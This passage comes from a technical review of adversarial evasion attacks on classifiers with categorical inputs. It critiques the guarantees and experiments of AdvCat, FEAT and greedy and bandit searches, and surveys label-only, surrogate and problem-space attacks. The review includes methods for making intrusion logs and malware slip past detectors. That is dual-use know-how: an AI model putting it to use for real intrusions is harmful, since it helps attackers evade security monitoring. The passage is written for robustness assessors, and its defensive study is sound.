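Tree ensembles don't meet the smoothness condition. Their score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so it is neither continuous nor differentiable. FSGS can still attack them because it only needs the scores, but the guarantee no longer applies. The paper nevertheless says that AdvCat's results are provably accurate "regardless of the applications and the choice of ML models".

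Neither Wang and colleagues nor Orsini and colleagues report a measurement of γ for any classifier. In some other fields, researchers can at least show that γ isn't zero. *Performance-Complexity Tradeoffs in Greedy Weak Submodular Maximization with Random Sampling* (2019) concerns explaining data with a few terms, where Das and Kempe's work shows that γ is above zero if the matrix of coefficients is well-conditioned. An AdvCat assessor has no equivalent check, because the limits in the first theorem depend on the classifier's gradient and curvature, and the owner keeps the model private.

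The assessor could get an upper limit on γ from the queries, because any group of features that FSGS has tried both separately and together gives one, as B and C did. A low upper limit would be a useful warning. But the guarantee requires a lower limit, and finding one means knowing the joint effect of every group within the budget, and anyone who knew that would already know the best attack.

### The guarantee for random sampling

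Another problem with the guarantee for SGS is that Chen and colleagues proved the factor in it, (1 + 1/γ)⁻², for a different algorithm, Residual Random Greedy. Orsini and colleagues use that factor in their theorem and cite Chen and colleagues for the method. But Residual Random Greedy scores every remaining item and then picks one at random from the best few, whereas SGS picks items at random first and then takes the best of those.

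The order matters because its samples limit how well SGS can do, and the sample size r doesn't appear in the theorem. Suppose an input has 100 features and a margin of −1, and changing one particular feature brings the margin to zero, while changing the others does nothing. This problem is submodular, so according to the theorem SGS should reach −0.75 or better. With r = 1 and a budget of one, SGS has a 1 per cent chance of picking the right feature in the first round, and the average margin after that round is −0.99.

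*Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) gives a guarantee that covers this kind of sampling. The result is at least 1 − e^(−γ) − δ of the best possible when averaged over random runs, though a single run can do worse. The δ term is larger when the samples are smaller. An assessor who reports SGS results would need to state the sample size and, ideally, repeat the search with different random draws.

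### Evasions that greedy search misses

Greedy search can be a good attack even though its guarantee is weak. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary greedy search did about as well as their randomised version on real problems such as summarising videos, and often better. They took this as a sign that greedy search works well on problems not designed to defeat it. Wang and colleagues report that FSGS succeeded on every test input for their standard LSTMs, but it needed an average of only 1.00 changes. FSGS tries each individual change in its first round, so this result doesn't test how well it combines changes.

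Other experiments show greedy search missing evasions. Lei and colleagues compared it with a method that uses gradients to select five words at a time and then tries replacing them jointly. Both methods attacked the convolutional network, could replace up to 20 per cent of the words, and chose from the same replacements. Greedy search succeeded on 28.4 per cent of news articles and the joint method on 45.4 per cent, so greedy search missed an available evasion in at least 17 per cent of the articles. Part of the gap may come from dropout, which makes the scores noisy. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise can hide the effect of changing one word.

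Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, made a more direct comparison. They first picked the features with the largest individual effects, then searched for the best values to give them, either greedily or by trying every combination. With two changes, the success rates were:

| Data | Greedy | Every combination |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion logs | 71.3% | 81.2% |
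| News articles | 60.7% | 67.4% |
| Gene sequences | 74.4% | 79.0% |

This greedy search is simpler than FSGS because it never drops a feature. It also fixes each value once chosen, as FSGS appears to do, judging by AdvCat's query formula. It was much faster on the intrusion logs, averaging 38 seconds against 2,028. Trying every combination covered only the two preselected features, so it was not a complete search either.

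"Provably optimal" fairly describes the exact methods for tree ensembles, which return the smallest alteration that exists, but it isn't justified for FSGS or SGS. In an audit using Xu and colleagues' intrusion logs, an assessor who relied on their greedy search would have reported that 28.7 per cent of the inputs withstood two changes, when the true figure was at most 18.8 per cent.

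## Bandit search and gradient ranking

AdvCat and FEAT both propose a search that avoids FSGS's slow testing of subsets and chooses the next feature with a multi-armed bandit rule. AdvCat calls its version upper-confidence-bound search (UCBS). FEAT adds a ranking by gradients and needs far fewer queries, but an assessor needs access to the model's internals to calculate gradients.

### The multi-armed bandit

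A gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose average payouts differ and are unknown. If the gambler always plays the machine with the best average so far, they may never discover a better one, but if they keep trying them all, they waste money on bad machines. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) defines the general problem as dividing limited resources between competing choices, with only partial knowledge, to maximise the expected gain.

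The upper-confidence-bound rule gives each machine a score, which is its average payout plus a bonus for having been tried less, and always plays the machine with the highest score. In AdvCat the bonus is

√(α × log t / 2k),

where t is the number of the current round, k is the number of times the gambler has played this machine, and α sets the weight on exploration. Suppose one machine has averaged 0.60 over 50 plays and another 0.50 over two. With α = 4, their scores in round 52 are 1.00 and 2.49, so the gambler tries the second machine again. If it keeps paying less, its bonus shrinks and the gambler goes back to the first.

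### Features as slot machines

In UCBS, each feature is a machine, and playing it means changing that feature. The reward is the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong class after the change. The search first tries every feature once. It then repeatedly picks the feature with the highest score, adds it to the set S of changed features, and queries the classifier with all the changes in S. Orsini and colleagues give the number of queries for T rounds as n × m + T. For a log sequence with five rounds, that is 22,065 queries, compared with 575,766 for FSGS.

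The saving comes with a risk of missing evasions, because UCBS only adds features to S and never tests whether the attack would do better without an earlier choice. In the four-feature example, the attack has to change B and C together. With two classes, the starting margin of −0.6 corresponds to a confidence of 0.20 in the wrong class. The first four queries give rewards of 0.35 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.20 for D. All four features have the same bonus, so UCBS picks A. With a budget of two, it can then add only one more feature, and no pair that includes A has a margin above −0.2. UCBS therefore reports the input as safe, whereas FSGS found the evasion by dropping A.

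The comparison with gambling is also loose. A slot machine pays a random amount, so playing it again gives the gambler new information. A classifier returns the same scores for the same input every time, unless it has some randomness, such as dropout. The assessor is instead uncertain about how changes combine, and an average for each feature doesn't capture that.

AdvCat also computes a feature's average reward in an unusual way. It divides the feature's total reward by the total number of rounds, so every round in which the search picked another feature counts as a reward of zero. The average therefore falls while the search picks other features, even though those rounds provide no new information about this one.

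### What the regret bound measures

Regret is the gambler's expected loss compared with playing the best machine every time. Let Δ be the gap between the best machine's average payout and another machine's. Orsini and colleagues use a bound of a standard form, which they cite from a 2002 paper by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer:

expected regret after T rounds ≤ the sum, over all features with Δ > 0, of (2α/Δ) × log T + (α/(α − 2)) × Δ.

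They conclude that UCBS is guaranteed to find a high-quality set of features. The conclusion doesn't follow, because regret is measured against the best single feature, while an attacker needs the best combination. In the four-feature example, A has the highest individual reward, so a search that picked A in every round would have no regret but would never get the margin above −0.3.

The bound is also far too loose for such short searches. With α = 4, a single feature with a gap of 0.1 contributes about 129 to the bound over five rounds, but picking it all five times would add only 0.5 to the regret. The bound grows slowly with T, so it becomes informative for a gambler who plays thousands of times, but an attack with a budget of five changes ends long before that.

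### FEAT step by step

An ordinary bandit search has to try every machine at least once, which already takes 22,060 queries on a log sequence. FEAT avoids this by using gradients to decide which features are worth trying. Bao and colleagues call this step orthogonal matching pursuit, after a method for building up an approximation one component at a time. The whole search goes as follows:

1. Treat the 0/1 indicators as numbers between 0 and 1, calculate the gradient of the classifier's score for each, and rank the features by the size of their gradients.
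2. Keep the top L features.
3. Try changing each of them and record the reward.
4. Run τ bandit rounds. Each round picks the feature with the highest score, adds it to S and changes it in the input.
5. Go back to step 1 with the altered input, until the attack succeeds or runs out of budget or time.

The reward is the margin plus 1, which keeps it from being negative. (The main text subtracts the correct class's confidence on the original input, but Bao and colleagues use the altered input in the appendix, which gives the actual margin.) A feature's score is

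μ + √(α × δ² × log t / k) + log t / k,

where μ is the average of its rewards, δ² is their variance, and t and k are as before. The middle term gives more exploration to features with erratic rewards.

The paper's first theorem is meant to justify the ranking. It gives an upper limit on how much the classifier's score can change, based on the gradient and how quickly the gradient changes. This limit can show that some features don't matter, but a feature with a large gradient may still have little effect, and one with zero gradient may have a large effect. In the earlier made-up classifier with a margin of −0.6 + 0.7 × b × c, both gradients are zero at the start, but changing the two features together evades the classifier. FEAT would rank these features last and, if L were small, would never try them.

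FEAT also fails on the four-feature example. Feature A has the largest individual effect, so FEAT changes it first and, like UCBS, cannot change it back.

### How much the bandit rule does

When the budget allows only a few changes, the last term of FEAT's score can outweigh the rewards. In round five, it adds 1.61 to the score of a feature tried once and 0.80 to the score of one tried twice. Rewards lie between 0 and 2, so the search usually picks the less-tried feature unless its average reward is much lower. In practice, FEAT comes close to changing the most promising features one after another.

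The tests of α support this reading. On the intrusion logs with a budget of five, Bao and colleagues report:

| α | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 352 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 113 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 111 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 119 | 0.93 |

In the formula above, α affects only the variance term, and the researchers report that the variance is low for the features that matter. Setting α to 0 should therefore make little difference, but it tripled the number of queries and lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. The proof in the appendix uses a slightly different score, in which α² multiplies the last term, so α = 0 removes the bonus. The results fit that version better. With α at 2 or more, its bonus would be large enough to outweigh most differences in reward. On the malware reports, the values 2, 4 and 8 gave identical query counts and success rates.

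FEAT's regret bound is

expected regret after T rounds ≤ the sum, over the top L features, of 8 × (δ²/Δ + 2) × log T + (α/(α − 2)) × Δ.

Even if the variance is zero, each feature adds at least 16 × log T to the bound, or about 26 after five rounds. Total regret over five rounds can't exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative for a search this short. The bound also requires α to be above 2. It measures regret only against the best of the L features that survived the ranking, so the regret doesn't increase if the ranking discards the feature that the attack needs.

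Bao and colleagues argue that the ranking improves the bound because it leaves features with small gaps. But the gap is the denominator of δ²/Δ, so smaller gaps can make the bound worse unless the variance also falls.

### Rewards that drift

Bandit theory of this kind assumes that the distribution of each option's rewards stays the same. But changing a feature alters the input, which may alter the effect of every other change. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To address it, FEAT considers only the most sensitive features, whose rewards they found to be more stable, and restarts the bandit search every τ rounds with a new ranking. They say this works empirically "though lack of proof".

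As evidence that rewards are stable, the appendix reports the rewards of the ten most sensitive features over six further rounds. On all four datasets, the variation in each feature's rewards was less than 1 per cent of their average. This shows that rewards can be stable for a while, but it is strange for an attack that is making progress. The reward is the margin plus 1, so an attack that raises the margin from −0.65 to zero raises the reward from 0.35 to 1. If the rewards hardly changed, the margin can't have changed much either. The measurements probably come from rounds when the search was stuck or had already made its largest gain.

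It is also unclear how often FEAT restarts. The main text sets τ to a third of the budget. For the intrusion logs this gives one or two rounds, which is barely enough for a bandit search to learn anything. But Bao and colleagues state in the appendix that τ = 5 and τ = 6 worked best. With those values and a budget of five, FEAT could use up all its changes before ranking the features again.

### FEAT's experiments

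Bao and colleagues tested FEAT on four datasets:

- Yelp-5 contains restaurant and business reviews with ratings from one to five stars. The researchers trained on 650,000 reviews and held back 50,000.
- IPS is the intrusion data, with 242,467 sequences.
- PEDec contains reports on the behaviour of 20,000 harmless Windows programs and 10,972 malicious ones.
- EHR contains the medical visits of 7,314 patients, and the classifier predicts heart failure.

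The malware classifier was a small convolutional network, and the other three were LSTMs. Accuracy on unaltered data was between 92 and 94 per cent, except on Yelp-5, where it was 61 per cent. Each attack had 1,000 seconds per input.

The researchers compared FEAT with FSGS and two white-box attacks. OMPGS is FSGS restricted to features with large gradients, and GradAttack is the joint method that Lei and colleagues used on text. FEAT-B is a version of FEAT that draws its L features at random, so it needs no gradients. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack, followed by the success rate. Each attack could make up to six changes on Yelp-5 and EHR, five on IPS and 14 on PEDec.

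| Attack | Yelp-5 | IPS | PEDec | EHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | 24,000; 0.97 | 37,000; 0.80 | 213,256; 0.88 | 58,000; 0.84 |
| FEAT-B | 2,057; 0.90 | 2,500; 0.74 | 9,959; 0.87 | 7,108; 0.94 |
| GradAttack | 10,000; 0.78 | 2,100; 0.59 | 18,563; 0.67 | 204; 0.94 |
| OMPGS | 7,000; 0.96 | 127; 0.77 | 27,758; 0.80 | 35; 0.94 |
| FEAT | 887; 0.97 | 111; 0.92 | 5,923; 0.91 | 20; 0.94 |

FEAT had or tied for the highest success rate on every dataset and always used the fewest queries of these five. However, the query counts favour the white-box attacks because they include only requests for the classifier's confidence. Calculating a gradient also takes a pass through the model, and it gives information about all 22,060 indicators at once.

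The time limit explains at least some of FSGS's failures. On the malware reports, it averaged 435 seconds and about 490 queries a second. At that speed, it could complete five rounds within the 1,000-second limit, while the budget allowed 14 changes. FEAT's higher success rate on these reports shows that it is the better search for an assessor with limited time, but FSGS might match it if given longer.

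Small differences in the table probably mean little. A larger budget can't make FSGS worse on the same inputs and scores, yet its success rate on Yelp-5 fell from 0.97 to 0.95 when Bao and colleagues raised the budget from six changes to eight.

On Yelp-5, the researchers also tested two attacks designed for text. TextFooler needed only 167 queries and succeeded on 88 per cent of reviews, while TextBugger needed 23 and succeeded on 64 per cent. Domain knowledge therefore reduced the number of queries needed here. FEAT succeeded more often, but some of its advantage may come from choosing words more freely than TextFooler, which accepts only replacements with similar embeddings.

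### The 111 queries

The figure of 111 queries on the intrusion logs is hard to reconcile with the method's own cost formula, which is

(L × M + τ) × T,

where M is the number of values per feature and T is the number of times FEAT repeats the whole procedure. A log entry has 1,103 possible values, so a single pass with only one feature should take more than 1,103 queries. With L = 5 and τ = 5, one pass takes 5,520. The health records have the same problem, with 4,130 possible codes and an average of 20 queries.

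One possible explanation is that FEAT uses the gradient to choose the replacement value as well as the feature, and so needs only L + τ queries per pass. The formula for OMPGS has no M, and its query counts on these two datasets are similar to FEAT's. But Bao and colleagues write that FEAT evaluates all the candidate words on Yelp-5 at the start of the search, which suggests that it tries the values. This would also help to explain why FEAT beat OMPGS by 15 percentage points on the intrusion logs. That gap is harder to explain if both attacks take their values from the gradient, especially as OMPGS tests combinations more thoroughly and averaged only two seconds per input.

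The experiment may instead have used a different encoding from the one in the main text. In the appendix, Bao and colleagues list 1,103 attributes for the intrusion data and 4,130 for the health records. If each attribute records whether an event occurs in the sequence, then M is only 2 and 111 queries would be plausible. But a budget of five would then allow five changes among 1,103 yes/no attributes, which is a different problem from replacing five entries out of 20.

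The appendix doesn't settle the question. An assessor planning to use FEAT on similar logs should allow for thousands of queries per input and treat the 333-fold saving over FSGS with caution.

### What the gradients contribute

FEAT-B shows roughly how much FEAT loses without gradients. Its success rate was 18 percentage points lower than FEAT's on the intrusion logs and four points lower on the malware reports. On the health records it succeeded as often as FEAT but took 7,108 queries instead of 20.

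Bao and colleagues measured how far changing each feature shifts the classifier's output on average, which helps explain the pattern. In the intrusion data, one feature has an average effect above 0.5 and all the others are below 0.2, so a random sample that misses this feature puts the attack at a serious disadvantage. In the malware data, the effects of all 5,000 features lie between 0.435 and 0.502, so a random sample is nearly as good as the top-ranked features.

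The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients, though. According to the cost formulas, FEAT-B draws its features once, while FEAT chooses new ones on every pass. Some of FEAT's advantage may therefore come from having several chances to find good features. A version of FEAT-B that drew a new sample on each pass would separate the two effects.

### Gradients and a private model

The FEAT paper's results table lists FEAT as white-box, which rules it out for an owner who won't share the model. For such owners, Orsini and colleagues offer UCBS, which does not use gradient ranking.

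The choice of method affects how long an audit takes and what it finds. At ten queries a second, UCBS would need about 37 minutes for one log sequence. FEAT-B's average of 2,500 queries would take about four minutes, and FEAT's reported 111 would take 11 seconds. In FEAT's experiment on the intrusion logs, an assessor using FEAT-B would have reported that 26 per cent of inputs survived, compared with 8 per cent using FEAT.

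An owner could calculate the gradients and send the assessor only the ranked list of features. This would keep the parameters private, but the list would still reveal something about the model, and the assessor would have to trust that it was correct. This approach also wouldn't work for tree ensembles, which have no useful gradients. FEAT and UCBS both need confidence scores, so neither works if the classifier returns only a label.

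### Ranking features without gradients

For images, attackers can estimate a gradient from queries alone. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* describes a method that treats this estimation as a bandit problem and saves queries by reusing information from earlier steps. Such methods rely on small changes to the input, so they don't work on log entries. The nearest equivalent is to try each replacement in full, as UCBS does in its first 22,060 queries.

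A method needing fewer queries for the intrusion logs would be to delete each entry in turn and measure how far the margin rises, which takes 20 queries. Trying every value for the five entries that raise it most would take another 5,515, for a total of about a quarter of the queries UCBS uses. This method requires a classifier that accepts sequences with gaps, and it would miss entries that matter only in combination. FEAT's experiments compare gradients only with a random sample, so they don't show how much of the gradients' advantage this simpler ranking could recover.

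*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) replaces gradients with SHAP values, which estimate each feature's contribution to a prediction and can be computed for any type of model. The attack picks features at random, favouring those with larger SHAP values. The paper reports success rates consistently above 90 per cent on models ranging from classical classifiers to ones based on large language models.

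This removes the need for gradients, but the saving in queries is less certain. Kazoom and colleagues say the attack needs only predicted labels and a small number of queries. Their formula for the query count covers finding and refining an adversarial example, but not calculating the SHAP values. Estimating these for an unknown model usually means querying it on many altered versions of the input. An assessor would have to add those queries to the total or get the values from the model's owner.

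Black-box attacks are now common. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* counted 61 attacks on tabular models in a literature search in early 2025, of which 32 were black-box, 23 white-box and six grey-box. But researchers have continued to develop gradient methods for categorical data. Xu and colleagues turn the choice of categories into a continuous problem, solve it with gradients, and report a significant advantage over search-based attacks. CAA, an attack on deep tabular models by Cordy and co-authors, combines a gradient attack with a search-based one.

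Four of FEAT's five authors later worked on a way to evaluate robustness without running an attack. *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gradient-based measure of how sensitive a classifier is to each feature and of the shape of its decision boundary. The paper reports that using the measure in training to make classifiers less sensitive improved accuracy under attack by about 0.4 to 12.2 per cent on average over the best existing robust training methods. An owner can calculate the measure on a private model without outside help. Unlike an attack, it doesn't produce altered inputs that an outsider could check with a query.

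## Attacking when only the label is returned

An owner who keeps a model private may also want to withhold its confidence scores, but neither FEAT nor AdvCat includes an attack that uses only labels.

In the four-feature example, an assessor with scores learns from four queries that A raises the margin most and that D doesn't raise it at all. With only labels, all four queries return the correct class, and so does every pair except B and C. On a log sequence, FSGS would use its first 22,060 queries to test single changes. If none of them evaded the classifier, the labels would give the assessor no basis for preferring one entry to another, so the assessor would have to guess. If 1,000 of the 231 million two-swap variants evade, random guessing takes about 231,000 queries on average, or more than six hours at ten queries a second.

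Labels are more informative near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can flip the label. Label-only attacks therefore tend to start from an input that already gets the label the attacker wants, then move towards the original input.

### Walking along the boundary

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), does this for images. It starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong, such as the original blended with enough random noise. Each round then has three steps:

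1. Move along the straight line towards the original and find the boundary by binary search. Each label halves the stretch that remains, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
2. Add small random changes to the image at the boundary (100 in the first round, more later) and query each result. Some land in the wrong class and others in the correct one. Averaging the changes, with a minus sign for those that land in the correct class, gives an estimate of the gradient's direction.
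3. Take a step in that direction, deeper into the wrong class, halving the step until the classifier gets the image wrong. The next binary search starts from there.

On small colour photographs, 1,000 queries brought the median altered image to within a distance of 0.56 of the original, an average change of less than 3 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. An earlier label-only method reached only 2.78 with the same number of queries. Larger photographs are harder to attack, and if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, an unnoticeable change can take tens of thousands of queries.

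The method copes with classifiers that have no useful gradients, so a tree ensemble is not necessarily an obstacle, but it does need numeric inputs. Log entries offer no midpoints for the binary search and no small changes for the gradient estimate. If the assessor rounds each probe to the nearest valid record, all 100 become the same record and return the same label. (Without such rounding, the output can be invalid, as the impossible State values mentioned earlier show.)

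Distance is also a problem when data mixes categories and numbers. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that changing a category from [0,1,0] to [1,0,0] is a large jump of fixed size, while a numeric field can move by any amount. An attack that minimises ordinary distance therefore tends to leave the categories alone, even if changing them is the easiest way to evade the classifier.

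*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* describes a 2021 adaptation of the method for fraud detection. It checks the type of every field and measures distance by how likely a human inspector is to look at the change.

### Putting categories in order

Categorical features have no midpoints, so *Boundary on the Table* orders each feature's values by their SHAP values. Neighbouring values then have a similar influence on the prediction, whatever they mean. The attack makes larger and larger changes until the label flips, then does a binary search between the last correctly classified record and the first misclassified one. Finally, it moves one feature at a time back towards its original value, rounds to a valid category, and keeps the move if the label stays wrong.

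Kazoom and colleagues tested eight models on five public datasets, covering credit card approvals, forest types, Titanic passengers, tic-tac-toe positions and a balance scale that tips left, tips right or stays level. The attack succeeded every time on the Titanic, tic-tac-toe and balance scale data. On the credit card and forest data it succeeded on 95 to 98 per cent of records for every model except a language model without fine-tuning, against which it always succeeded. That model classified only 22 to 53 per cent of records correctly before the attack, so the attack's success against it means little.

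These rates are limited evidence of robustness. The results don't include the number of features changed, and without a perturbation budget an attacker could replace the whole record with one from another class. On two of the datasets, an alteration can also change the correct answer, so the classifier's new answer may be right. Moving a weight on the balance scale can tip it the other way, and changing a square in a finished game of tic-tac-toe can change the result.

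It is also unclear how many queries the attack needs, because Kazoom and colleagues report only iterations, and one iteration can take several queries. The attack averaged between 3.3 and 7.6 iterations on the three easier datasets and nearly always reached the limit of ten on the other two. They also don't explain how the attacker would get the SHAP values from labels alone. A tic-tac-toe square has three possible values, but the same approach on the intrusion logs would need an influence estimate for each of 1,103 events, possibly in each of 20 positions.

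### How many queries an evasion takes

The idea of measuring a classifier's weakness by counting queries is much older. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered an attacker who starts with one input that the classifier rejects and one that it accepts, can query any other input, and incurs a penalty for every change to an ideal message. They call a type of classifier easy to evade if the attacker can always find the lowest-penalty accepted input with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the length of the classifier's description. A weaker version of the definition requires only an accepted input whose penalty is at most k times the minimum.

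Linear classifiers with numeric features are easy to evade almost perfectly. The attacker finds a point on the boundary, measures each feature's weight by moving along that feature until the label flips, and then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

Yes/no features are harder because the attacker can't measure a feature's weight by changing it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can still evade the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from an accepted message and treats it as a list of changes to the ideal spam message. They undo every unnecessary change, then look for pairs of changes that they can replace with a single new one. They stop when neither step works.

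The first half of this procedure works well on the four-feature example. Suppose any alteration that includes both B and C evades the classifier, and start with all four features changed. Undoing A leaves the label wrong, so A stays undone. Undoing either B or C restores the correct label, so both changes stay. Undoing D leaves the label wrong, so only B and C remain changed. This takes four labels and finds the evasion that UCBS missed with full access to the scores.

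Lowd and Meek tried the full method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. The median number of queries was:

| Words the attacker could use | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

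More than half of the runs ended within 17 per cent of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50 per cent. Using a short word list cut the queries by about nine-tenths and added only a few changes. For the maximum entropy filter, the median rose from 10 words to 12. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that flipped the label, which made up 16 per cent of runs on one filter and 28 per cent on the other.

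On the intrusion logs, an assessor could start from a "common" sequence and restore the entries of the urgent one, which takes about 20 queries per pass. The replacement step would take far more queries. With eight changes left, there are 28 pairs to undo, 12 unchanged entries to alter and 1,102 new events for each, or about 370,000 combinations. The guarantee would also no longer hold, because the proof relies on the weights adding up, which they don't do in an LSTM.

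*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends Lowd and Meek's approach to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Learning the whole boundary of such a classifier can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but finding an evasion that changes the input almost as little as possible doesn't have to.

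### Looking for anything that gets through

Some attackers don't care how far an attack input is from the input they started with. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) proposed an early domain-agnostic attack of this kind, called Seed-Explore-Exploit. The attacker knows the number, type and range of the features and receives only "accept" or "reject". The attacker finds an accepted input (the seed), explores with 1,000 queries, and uses the results to produce 2,000 attack inputs.

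In the Anchor Points version, the attacker adds random noise to an accepted input and submits the result as a probe. If the classifier accepts the probe, it becomes an anchor point for further exploration. The attacker increases the noise when the classifier accepts many probes and reduces it when the classifier rejects many. To produce an attack input, the attacker adds a little noise to two anchor points and picks a random point on the line between them.

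The Reverse Engineering version also needs a rejected input. Each probe starts at the midpoint between an accepted and a rejected input and then moves at right angles to the line joining them, which spreads the probes along the boundary. The attacker trains a linear classifier on the 1,000 answers and uses it as a surrogate, which they can query without sending anything to the real classifier. They look for anchor points on the surrogate and submit only inputs that the surrogate accepts.

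Sethi and Kantardzic tested both versions on ten datasets. Linear classifiers accepted an average of 97.7 per cent of the Anchor Points inputs and 91.2 per cent of the Reverse Engineering inputs. On the three security datasets, they also tried other classifiers, including Google's online prediction service, whose model type was undisclosed. The table gives the percentage of inputs accepted, first for Anchor Points and then for Reverse Engineering.

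| Classifier under attack | Spam | Network intrusion | Telling bots from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93; 71 | 99; 93 | 99; 97 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93; 99 | 99; 93 | 99; 92 |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 48; 84 | 100; 99 | 99; 92 |
| Decision tree | 8; 11 | 89; 54 | 97; 83 |
| Random forest | 99; 98 | 92; 27 | 93; 89 |
| Google's service | 100; 100 | 100; 100 | 99; 97 |

The decision tree for spam did best because it relied on a few key features, which random noise tends to miss. A linear surrogate was also a poor guide to some more complicated models, such as the random forest for intrusions.

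The researchers counted an input as a success if the classifier accepted it, without checking whether it was still spam or still an intrusion. In the test on Google's spam classifier, the surrogate labelled only 48 per cent of the original emails correctly, yet Google's classifier accepted every input that the surrogate had accepted, probably because it accepted most possible inputs. The linear classifier on one medical dataset accepted 99 per cent of the exploratory probes. The researchers also turned categories into yes/no variables and then added continuous noise to them, so an attack record could contain fractions of several network protocols.

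### Two different audit questions

Whether these results matter depends on what the attacker needs. The bot detector in the table distinguishes bots from people by their mouse movements while they solve a puzzle. A bot can get past it with any accepted movement that it can reproduce, so an audit should test whether an outsider can find one. The attacker also benefits from having varied movements, because the owner can block one that is repeated. In a simulation, a blacklist that also caught near-copies stopped 45 per cent of Anchor Points inputs on average, but it stopped none of the Reverse Engineering inputs on eight of the ten datasets.

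An intruder has to carry out a particular intrusion, so a random sequence that the detector labels "common" is no use to them. The detector's owner needs to know whether it would still catch a given intrusion if the intruder changed up to five entries. AdvCat addresses this question, and robust accuracy measures the answer. Robust accuracy can differ widely from the same detector's results on random sequences. A detector may accept nearly all random sequences and still catch every real intrusion after five changes, or reject nearly all of them and miss an intrusion after a single swap.

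### Attacking a surrogate

A surrogate can also help with the second question. The assessor could query the real classifier for the labels of many log sequences, train an LSTM on the answers, and run FEAT on that LSTM, which has both gradients and scores. Only the finished alterations would go to the real classifier, at one query each. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* lists seven attacks on tabular data that work through a surrogate. (A good surrogate is also a partial copy of the owner's model, which the owner may not want an outsider to have.)

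An alteration that fools the surrogate may not fool the real classifier. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that surrogate attacks often need a carefully designed surrogate, or even some of the original training data. If few alterations carry over, the assessor can't easily tell whether the classifier is robust or the surrogate is bad.

Recent work on images suggests that the same classifiers can also rank differently under surrogate attacks than under query attacks. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2026) varied the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts a model. Lower rates improved robustness to surrogate attacks by up to 64 per cent, while higher rates improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28 per cent. In Zimmer and Karame's explanation, a higher rate makes the model's output change more smoothly, so an attacker needs larger alterations to fool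 it directly. The smoother model also behaves more like a typical surrogate, so alterations that fool the surrogate are more likely to fool the model too.

Their query attack used confidence scores, so the effect may differ with labels alone or with categorical data. Assessors still have good reason to run both attacks and count an input as vulnerable if either succeeds. The direct attack could start from the surrogate's failed alterations, undoing or replacing changes near the boundary, where labels are most informative.

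## Keeping altered inputs realistic

The searches in FEAT and AdvCat can replace any log entry with any other event, including the entry that records a break-in. Suppose this swap changes the classifier's label from "urgent" to "common". If the intruder can edit the log, the break-in happened and the detector missed it. If the intruder can't, the altered sequence describes a session that never took place, and "common" may be the right label for it. The classifier returns the same scores in both cases, so the assessor can't determine which one applies by querying it.

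### The feature vector and the real object

An attacker needs a usable object, such as a program that runs or a transaction that a bank will accept. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of such objects the problem space. The feature space contains the vectors that classifiers work on, and a feature mapping turns each object into a vector. An attack that searches the feature space must then find an object that maps to the altered vector. For software, the mapping usually can't be reversed, because many programs can share one vector and some vectors match no program.

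Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that the designer of a realistic attack has to specify:

- The available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make to the object, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The preserved semantics are what the object must still do afterwards. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the designer has to settle for a set of tests.
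- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the alteration survives whatever happens before the classifier sees the object. One earlier attack disguised Android malware by adding entries to the app's manifest, but a tool that detects unused permissions could strip them out again.

Changing a real object also tends to alter features that the attacker didn't target, which the paper calls side-effect features. Its attack on Android malware transplants working code from one app to another, so a single transplant can change many features. The researchers conclude that limiting the number of changed features matters less for such attacks. On a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded a leading malware detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app.

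The vector is easy to convert back into an intrusion log because each code stands for one event. But a log is only a record of what happened on a machine, so an assessor has to decide whether the attacker alters the record or the behaviour behind it. The two choices give very different feasible sets.

### Where AdvCat gets its domain knowledge

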